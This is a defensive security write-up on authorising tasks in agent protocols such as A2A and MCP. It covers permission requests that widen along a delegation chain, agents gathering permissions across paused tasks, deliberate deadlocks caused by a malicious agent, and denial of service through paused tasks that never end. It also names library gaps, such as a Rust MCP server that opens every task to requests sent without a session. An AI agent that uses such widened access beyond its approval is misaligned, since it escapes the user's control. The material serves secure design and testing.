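| A2A 7.6.1 to 7.6.3, on requesting and delivering credentials | Released in version 1.0 |
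| A2A 7.6.4, on what an approval covers | Working draft in August 2026 |
| Signed delegation record | Proposed by Lotfi and colleagues |

An agent that treats one approval as permission for everything may therefore comply with the released text of section 7.6. Its operator would have to prohibit such blanket approval in the agent's own policy.

### Requests that grow along the chain

Lotfi and colleagues also list "Auth Scope Amplification", in which an agent ends up with more permission than it should have. They give no example, but link it to the sections of A2A on requesting authorisation and passing requests along a chain. Those sections require an explanation in words but not a precise statement of the permission, and they do not require an intermediary to pass on a request unchanged.

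A request could grow like this:

| Agent | Permission it asks for |
|---|---|
| C | Read Tuesday's entries in one calendar |
| B | Read all the user's calendars |
| A | Read and change all the user's calendars |

None of the agents has to be malicious. B may use a standard request for calendar access, and A may expand it to avoid interrupting the user again. If the user approves A's version and C receives the credential, C can delete every appointment, although it asked only to read one day's entries.

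If the original request stayed attached and signed, A could compare it with B's version, and the user could see what C needed. Each intermediary should be allowed to narrow the request but not widen it. An intermediary that needs more access for its own work should ask for it separately.

Permissions can also build up, because A2A lets a task pause and resume any number of times. An agent might ask to read the user's contacts at 9:00, to read a confidential report at 10:00 and to send email at 11:00. Each request looks reasonable, but together they let the agent email the report to every contact. If the agent had to give up each permission after using it, it would never hold all three at once. If it keeps them, the approval screen should show what the task can already do.

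### Agents that wait for each other

A chain of agents can also form a circle. Suppose A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C needs a document that A can provide. C creates a new task at A. A limits its workload by running only one task at a time for each job, so it queues the new one. The first task is waiting for B, B is waiting for C, and C is waiting for a task that A will not start until the first one ends.

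Lotfi and colleagues list this deadlock as a way to deny service. Each agent is behaving reasonably and every task is in a valid state, so polling a task shows only that it is waiting or working. A malicious C could cause the deadlock deliberately by sending its request back to A.

A can't easily recognise the circle, because C's request arrives as a new task with nothing linking it to the first. The signed delegation record would help here too, because if A found its own name in the chain, it could refuse the request or run it immediately. A limit on the chain's length would not detect a circle this short, but it would stop a request from going round indefinitely.

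### Pauses without a time limit

A2ABreak also finds that A2A sets no timeout for paused tasks. If nobody answers, a task can stay in "input-required" or "auth-required" forever.

Suppose a server can hold 200 unfinished tasks. An attacker with an ordinary account starts one a minute, always with a request vague enough to make the agent ask a question, and never answers. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, the server has no room for anyone else's tasks. A typical rate limit would not block the attacker, because one request a minute is too slow to trigger it.

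With a timeout, the number of abandoned tasks levels off at the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one may wait:

| Timeout | Places the attacker would fill at one task a minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No upper limit | Full after 200 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1,440 | Full after 200 minutes |
| 1 hour | 60 | 140 places left |

A one-day timeout makes no difference to this attack. A one-hour timeout keeps the server available, but it also ends the task of an honest user who goes to lunch. Limiting the number of paused tasks per customer works better. With a limit of ten, the attacker needs 20 accounts to fill the server, and users can have a day or more to answer.

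The server can also save a paused task to storage and free the worker, so that the task takes up a little disk space instead of one of the 200 places. This doesn't help when the task is holding something scarce, such as an aeroplane seat or a lock on a file. The server should then release the seat or lock after a short time and try to obtain it again when the answer arrives.

An MCP task's lifetime can act as a timeout unless the server makes it unlimited, which Mindgard advises against. The lifetime is counted from when the task is created, not from when it pauses, so a user who is asked a question near the end may have only minutes to answer.

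In a chain of agents, one unanswered question holds a task open at A, B and C, and their timeouts may differ. If C times out after an hour but A waits for a day, the user may approve a request that no longer exists. A2A's task status contains a state, a message and a timestamp but no deadline, so the agents need to agree on another way to pass the deadline up the chain. A can then show the user how long the request remains valid, and withdraw the request when C's task ends.

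## Access and transition checks for a task server

Most of the attacks described so far work because a server skips a check or makes its checks in the wrong order. A server can avoid both mistakes by sending every request about an existing task through one function:

```
HANDLE(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)                     # 1
    if there is no valid caller: return UNAUTHENTICATED
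    who = identity from the verified credentials       # 2
    repeat:
        t = find the task with this ID that who may access   # 3
        if t is missing: return NOT_FOUND
        if who may not perform this operation on t:    # 4
            return FORBIDDEN
        if t.state does not allow this operation:      # 5
            return WRONG_STATE
        if save_if_unchanged(t, change, log_entry):    # 6 and 7
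            return OK
```

Suppose Bob has found the ID of Alice's payment task and tries to cancel it. He has an account, so he passes step 1, and step 2 identifies him as Bob. Step 3 searches only Bob's own tasks and those shared with him. It finds nothing, so he gets the same reply as for an ID he made up. Alice's colleague Carol, who may view the task but not stop it, gets as far as step 4. She already knows that the task exists, so the server can tell her that she lacks permission.

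Step 6 is a compare-and-set. If another request has changed the task in the meantime, the handler returns to step 3 and rechecks both access and state. A read-only request has no change to save but still leaves a log entry.

| Step | Attack it stops | What a wrong order does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate | Polling without a login | If the lookup comes first, response times may show people without accounts which IDs are real |
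| 2. Derive the identity | Posing as another user in a header or message | Before step 1, the identity is only a claim |
| 3. Load by identity and ID | Reading, steering or cancelling a stranger's task | If the server loads by ID alone and compares owners later, any code in between can leak the task |
| 4. Check the operation | A viewer who answers or cancels | After step 6, the refusal comes too late to protect the task |
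| 5. Check the state | Changing a finished task | Before step 3, an "already finished" error reveals that a stranger's task exists |
| 6. Commit | Races between valid requests | If the server signals the worker first, the work may stop while the record still shows it running |
| 7. Log | Changes that nobody can trace | Before step 6, the log can show a cancellation that never took effect |

Swapping steps 4 and 5 does little harm if everyone who passes step 3 is allowed to read the task's state, but the other swaps cause faults.

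Step 2 is easy to get wrong because requests often contain fields that look like an identity. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes an X-User-ID header that only labels anonymous requests and cannot override the user that the credentials establish. A2A's "tenant" value should not override the credentials either, since AG2's client library lets a program choose a different tenant for each call. A2A Project's *Security Guide* for the .NET library tells developers to take the tenant from the caller's verified claims, API key or certificate, and never from a field in the request.

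The server should save the log entry in the same database transaction as the change, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other. Refused requests change nothing, so the server needs to log them separately. A caller who gets hundreds of "not found" replies in an hour is probably guessing task IDs. If a task ID works as a bearer token, the server should log a hash of it instead of the ID.

### Who may do what, and in which states

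Neither protocol prescribes a policy. The policy below suits a service whose tasks usually belong to one person. A viewer is someone the owner allows to follow the task, and an editor may also steer it. A delegated agent is software that acts on the task for the owner.

| Operation | Who may perform it | In which states |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Any authenticated user with access to the skill or tool, up to a limit | None yet; the server saves the owner with the new task |
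| Read | Owner, editors, viewers and the delegated agent; administrators see the state but not the contents | All, until the server deletes the task |
| List | Every user, but each sees only the tasks they may read | All |
| Subscribe | Owner, editors, viewers and the delegated agent | Any state that is not terminal |
| Answer | Owner and editors; the agent, for questions the owner leaves to it | input-required; in A2A also auth-required, and working if the agent accepts new instructions |
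| Cancel | Owner, editors and administrators; the agent, if its permission includes it | Any state that is not terminal, until the first irreversible step |

Some questions need a stricter rule about who may answer them. If a company requires a second person to approve payments, the task's owner may not answer the approval question. The server therefore has to store who may answer each question, as well as who may access the task.

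Webhooks also need a separate decision. According to A2A Project's *A2A Server*, the official Java library for A2A treats registering a webhook as a write but fetching a registration as a read. Only the owner should be able to fetch a registration, because it can contain the credentials that the receiver uses to recognise genuine updates. If the server returns it in full, a viewer could copy those credentials and send the owner false updates.

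### Administrators

An administrator should be able to stop a task when its owner is asleep, has left the company or has lost control of an account. This doesn't require permission to answer the task's questions or read its results, which may contain private data such as medical reports. The task's ID, owner, state and age are enough to find a runaway job.

The Java library makes it easy to give administrators too much access. It calls the same check in the developer's code, checkWrite, before a client cancels a task, registers a webhook or sends a message to an existing task. If checkWrite always allows administrators so that they can cancel tasks, it also lets them approve a payment by sending a message. The library passes the requested operation to the developer's code, so developers can limit the exception to cancellation, but the sample in the documentation doesn't use this information.

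Administrators should still have to pass the check on the task's state. Marking a payment as cancelled while the bank is processing it creates a false record, whoever does it. If a worker is stuck, the administrator needs a separate way to kill the process and record the outcome as unknown. In Agno, an administrator can record a cancellation even before a run starts, which helps with a queued job. But the "canceled" status in the reply only acknowledges the request, and the worker may still be running.

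### Agents that act for a user

Alice may use one agent to book travel and another to run the payroll. If the server records only that Alice owns both tasks, the travel-booking agent can use her authority to cancel the payroll. The server should therefore also record which agent each task belongs to, and accept a request only if Alice has permission and the task belongs to the agent making the request.

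OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permissions system, shows how to grant an agent permissions for a specific task. The agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the application stores the tools the task may use and links the task to one agent. If a different agent presents the same task, the check fails. The application separately checks that the user has access, so the task cannot exceed the user's own permissions even if its grant is broader.

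An agent that hands part of its job to a sub-agent can share the whole task or create a new one with fewer permissions. A new task is safer when the sub-agent needs only one tool, because sharing gives the sub-agent all of the original task's permissions. Sharing also makes it harder to tell from the task's permissions which agent took an action.

OpenFGA can limit how many times a task may use a tool, but the application supplies the current count at each check. If two calls arrive together when the task has used nine of its ten calls, the application may pass "nine" both times and allow eleven calls. To prevent this, the application has to reserve a call in the same step that checks the limit.

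OpenFGA advises deleting all of a task's permissions when the task completes. Those permissions cover what the task may do, such as sending a Slack message. The owner's permission to read the result must remain, or the owner will lose access just when the result is ready.

### The Java and Python libraries for A2A

In June 2026, kabir (2026) proposed a hook for the Java library in *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization*. The developer supplies a class with rules for reading, writing and creating tasks, and the library applies those rules to each request. The proposal was still open on 16 June, but the maintainers had merged and released it by 29 June, when WildFly's announcement listed it as the main feature of version 1.1.0.

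The hook is off unless the developer supplies that class. According to Quarkus, the shared read check in version 1.2.0 allows access when no class exists, and refuses it when a class exists but the library has not identified the caller. The documentation describes task authorisation as "optional", but the A2A Java SDK's README says that multi-user deployments "must configure this as a required security setting".

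A server should also save the owner together with the task. For an ordinary message, the proposal's reviewed code runs the agent first, takes the task ID from the agent's reply and only then records the owner. The library's default timeout for a blocking call to an agent is 30 seconds, so a task could exist for about that long without a recorded owner. During that time, Alice can't cancel the task if the developer's rule blocks access to tasks with unknown owners, while anyone with the ID can cancel it if the rule allows access. The README advises against allowing it.

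A reviewer found a related race, in which two requests could each find no owner and record one. The test code keeps the first owner, but the sample in the documentation calls "put", which in an ordinary Java map would replace the first owner with the second.

The sample code for cancellation has a smaller gap. It prevents a client from cancelling a task that is already completed or cancelled, but does not check for failed or rejected tasks. A server that uses this code could let a client change a task's status from "failed" to "cancelled", unless another part of the server prevents it. A monitoring system that counts failures would then miss that task.

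A2A's Python library stores the owner in the same database row as the task, which avoids the gap between the two. A function called OwnerResolver works out the owner from the request details, and the database store uses that owner when it saves, fetches or deletes a task. The code was in the development branch by 6 March 2026, when bartek-w (2026) merged *feat(compat): GRPC Server compatible with 0.3 client*. GitHub's *chore(1.0-dev): release 1.0.0-alpha.0* (2026) lists the feature as a breaking change in the alpha version of 17 March. The stable version 1.0.0 followed on 20 April, according to A2A Project's *Releases* (2026).

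The two designs suit different services. The Python store can find a user's tasks with one search, but it compares only a single owner value. A team can share tasks if the resolver returns the team's name, but every member then has the same permissions, so letting Carol view a task but not cancel it takes extra code.

The Java hook can express Carol's permission, but it has to run for each task in a list. The library's database store keeps fetching tasks until it has enough the caller may read to fill a page. On a server where a customer owns one task in a hundred, filling a page of 100 takes about 10,000 checks, or 20 seconds at two milliseconds each. A developer can avoid this by narrowing the database search to likely tasks before running the full check.

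In March, amit-raut proposed a hook for context ownership in the Python library, but neither library had adopted it. A maintainer replied on GitHub on 24 April that the library stores nothing by context and that agents can separate contexts themselves using the caller's identity. The maintainer had moved the proposal's other fix, for unsafe addresses, into a separate change. There is no public sign that the hook was ever merged.

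### Libraries that leave the check to developers

The .NET library for A2A has no such hook. Its security guide states that the library does not authenticate or authorise A2A requests or separate tenants. The guide tells developers to store the owner with every task and to check the tenant whenever a client reads a task, cancels it, resubscribes to it or manages its webhooks. This list omits sending a message to an existing task, as does A2A's own walk-through, but the guide's general instruction to enforce authorisation "per endpoint, per method, and per tenant" covers that operation.

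Docs.rs publishes the source code of *turul-mcp-server 0.3.9*, a Rust library for MCP servers that supports the four task requests of November 2025. When a request belongs to a session, the server compares that session with the one that created the task and returns "Task not found" if they differ. It skips this check when the request has no session. The cancel handler correctly compares the sessions before it looks at the task's state.

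When a request has no session, the server lets it read or cancel any task, and tasks/list returns all of them. A comment in the code describes this as intended. The library's tests create a task for one session, then read and cancel it without a session, and pass only if both requests succeed. On a server that accepts requests with and without sessions, an attacker could therefore read or cancel any task just by leaving the session out. Tasks saved without a session are also open to every session.

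Moving this code to MCP's July 2026 protocol, which has no sessions, would open every task to every caller. It is safer to refuse any request that doesn't identify its caller, unless the operator has chosen to rely on secret IDs.

ExMCP, the Elixir library, makes the check harder to forget. Every function in its storage interface takes an owner, made up of a user, a tenant and an intended audience, so any new store has to accept one. The interface has a single error for "not found or unauthorized" and another for an invalid change of state. It also separates requesting a cancellation from recording one. But each part of the owner may be empty, and if a server leaves all three empty for anonymous callers, those callers all share the same owner.

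| Library | What it supplied by late 2026 | What happens without an identity or setup |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Java | Optional hook, since 1.1.0 in June | Without the hook, any caller may read any task |
| A2A Python | Owner saved with each task, since 1.0.0 in April | Depends on what the resolver returns for an anonymous caller |
| A2A .NET | Written guidance | No access check |
| turul-mcp-server 0.3.9 | Session check | Every task is open to requests without a session |
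| ExMCP | Storage interface that requires an owner | Anonymous callers may share one owner |

### Credentials bound to one task

The request handler decides who may act on a task, but it does not limit what the task's agent may do to other systems. If the agent has an ordinary token that allows restarts, it can restart any service during any task until the token expires. A task-bound credential would let it restart only one service for one task.

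AGNTCY's illustration of such a credential uses the payments restart described earlier. Its fields are:

| Field | Value in the example | What the receiving server can check |
|---|---|---|
| iss | AGNTCY's sample identity service | Whether it trusts the issuer |
| sub | alex@example.com | Who the work is for |
| act | Two agents, one nested inside the other | Which agent is acting, and who delegated to it |
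| exp | 30 minutes after the task paused | Whether the credential is still valid |
| cnf | The fingerprint of a cryptographic key | Whether the sender holds that key |
| a2a | The task ID and contextId | Which task the approval belongs to |
| authorization_details | Restart, payments-api, on one MCP server | Whether the requested action matches |

The "cnf" field makes a stolen copy useless, and the last field prevents the agent from restarting the orders service instead.

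Binding the credential to the task does not ensure that it stops working when the task ends. The infrastructure server that performs the restart is separate from the A2A server that holds the task, and its only information about the task comes from the credential. It would have to query the A2A server to check whether the task is still open. Otherwise, if Alice cancels the task after five minutes, the credential keeps working for another 25.

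The example also has no unique ID or limit on use, so the agent could restart the payments service repeatedly during those 30 minutes. AGNTCY acknowledges that the design still needs rules for reuse. For a restart, the server should give each approval an ID and accept each approval only once. The ID would need to survive a crash for the same reason a payment's idempotency key must.

AGNTCY does not issue these credentials yet, but its identity service enforces rules about which tools, such as "gmail_find_email", an agent may use. An administrator can allow a tool, deny it or require approval. If approval is required, the service sends a notification to somebody's device and waits briefly for a decision. The service evaluates the rules on every call, so a change can take effect at once without waiting for a token to expire. But the rules apply to the agent in all its tasks.

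The design still lacks a standard way for an A2A message to name the operation it requests, and a way to move the A2A task into "auth-required" when a tool requires approval, instead of only blocking the call. The developers also still have to decide on the credential's format and how servers validate it. A working group was still specifying that format when AGNTCY described the design in August 2026.

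Cruz (2026) proposes a more detailed format in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, an Internet-Draft. The format adds a unique token ID, the intended recipient, limits on each action and a maximum number of delegations. When an agent exchanges its token for one that a sub-agent will use, the new token cannot include permissions the agent does not have. Cruz published the draft in February, and that version expired on 6 August.

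The draft's limits count requests per token, which is a flaw for long tasks. Suppose an agent may make 50 searches an hour, and its token lasts ten minutes. If every renewal starts a new count, the agent can make 300 searches an hour. Counting requests per task would fix this.

The draft also requires a token to state the task's purpose, such as "research_and_draft_article", and servers are expected to reject requests that don't fit it. AGNTCY's objection to checking actions against prose applies here too. AGNTCY's design uses the objective only as information for the person who approves the action, which seems more realistic.

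### When the checks lock out owners

A strict check can also refuse the person who created the task. Tying tasks to the user's identity instead of an access token lets owners return after their token is renewed. The Java sample identifies users by username, but usernames can be reused. If a company gives a departed employee's username to a new recruit, the recruit inherits the old tasks. Two identity providers may also each have a "jsmith", and the server would treat both as the same owner. Using the issuer's name together with its permanent ID for the user avoids both problems.

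Even that pair changes when a company moves to another identity provider. Before switching off the old provider, the operator has to create a table that matches old identities to new ones. An attacker who could add a row to the table would gain every task the victim owns, so the operator should protect changes to it as carefully as password resets.

A restart can also lock owners out if the server keeps the list of owners only in memory, as in the March proposal for contexts. Ghumare recommends database storage for both tasks and webhook registrations, because a registration in memory disappears if the operator deploys a new version while the task is running. The Python library's migration tool adds an owner column to existing tables, but tasks from before the upgrade have no recorded owner. Operators need to check who can access those tasks before deploying the new version.

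Some work runs without a caller. Version 1.0.2 of the Python library, released four days after 1.0.0, included a fix to "deliver push notifications across all owners". The release notes don't include the cause, but the likely one is that the sender runs in the background, where no user is logged in, and searched for webhooks under the wrong owner. Background workers need their own identity, with permission for their specific job.

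Cleanup is another such job. A user reported on GitHub that one in every 80 to 170 tasks became stuck in "submitted" on their servers, which ran version 1.0.3 of the Python library. Developers worked around this by periodically deleting old tasks in that state. If a server allows each customer ten unfinished tasks and counts the stuck ones, a customer could not start new work after roughly 800 to 1,700 tasks. The cleanup program should check the state and delete the task in one database operation, or it may delete a task that has just started.

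Tasks on anonymous servers have no owner who could be locked out, but only secret IDs protect them, so operators should avoid offering tasks that spend money or delete data. A stricter approach, given in Google's ADK documentation for JavaScript developers, is to reject unauthenticated A2A requests before any agent runs.

When an owner loses access, an administrator may have to transfer the task. An attacker could exploit this by calling the support desk and claiming to be the owner. The server should treat the transfer as a separate operation, notify the old owner and, unless the task is urgent, wait before completing the transfer.

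### Testing with two clients

Ghumare recommends that developers check A2A messages with the A2A Inspector, which displays raw messages beside a validation report, and the Integration Testing Kit, which checks whether different libraries work together. These tools can find a malformed message, but developers need a second user to detect a missing ownership check.

The proposal by amit-raut includes a small test in which a caller named "alice" starts a conversation, then a caller named "attacker" sends a message with the same contextId. The test passes if the server returns an error.

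A fuller test for tasks has these steps:

1. Alice creates a task that pauses for an answer. Bob creates one of his own, to prove that his account works.
2. Bob uses Alice's task ID to read, subscribe, answer, cancel and register a webhook. He also lists tasks and cites Alice's task as a reference in a new message.
3. Bob repeats the requests that name a task with a random ID. The replies should match those for Alice's task, apart from the ID itself.
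4. Alice reads her task. Its state should be the same, and its question should still be there.
5. Alice answers the question and receives her result.

Steps 1 and 5 matter because without them, a server that refuses everybody would pass. Step 4 would have caught the fault in the MCP Python library, where reading another client's task could remove that task's question.

Alice should then repeat her requests with a renewed token, from a second device and after a restart. The tester should also send each request without credentials and, on older MCP servers, without a session. That case would reveal the open tasks in turul-mcp-server.

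One route through the server may have a check that another lacks. *Apply A2A scope mappings correctly under custom prefixes* (Esoofally, July 2026) announced a fix so that Agno's scope checks also apply when a developer changes the web address of the A2A interface. The Java project tests authorisation over all three of A2A's connection types and includes compatibility with version 0.3. Six operations, three connection types and four kinds of caller (a stranger, a viewer, an administrator and someone with no credentials) make 72 cases for each protocol version, and an automated test can run them all whenever the code changes.

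Race conditions need a different test method, because two requests sent at nearly the same time may never overlap in the 20 milliseconds between the server's state check and its save. The developer can add a pause between those two steps in the test version of the server. The server then holds Alice's answer there while her colleague's cancellation goes through. When it resumes, it should detect the changed state and reject the answer.

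For payments, the tester also has to look outside the protocol, by using the bank's trial system and counting the payments that arrive.
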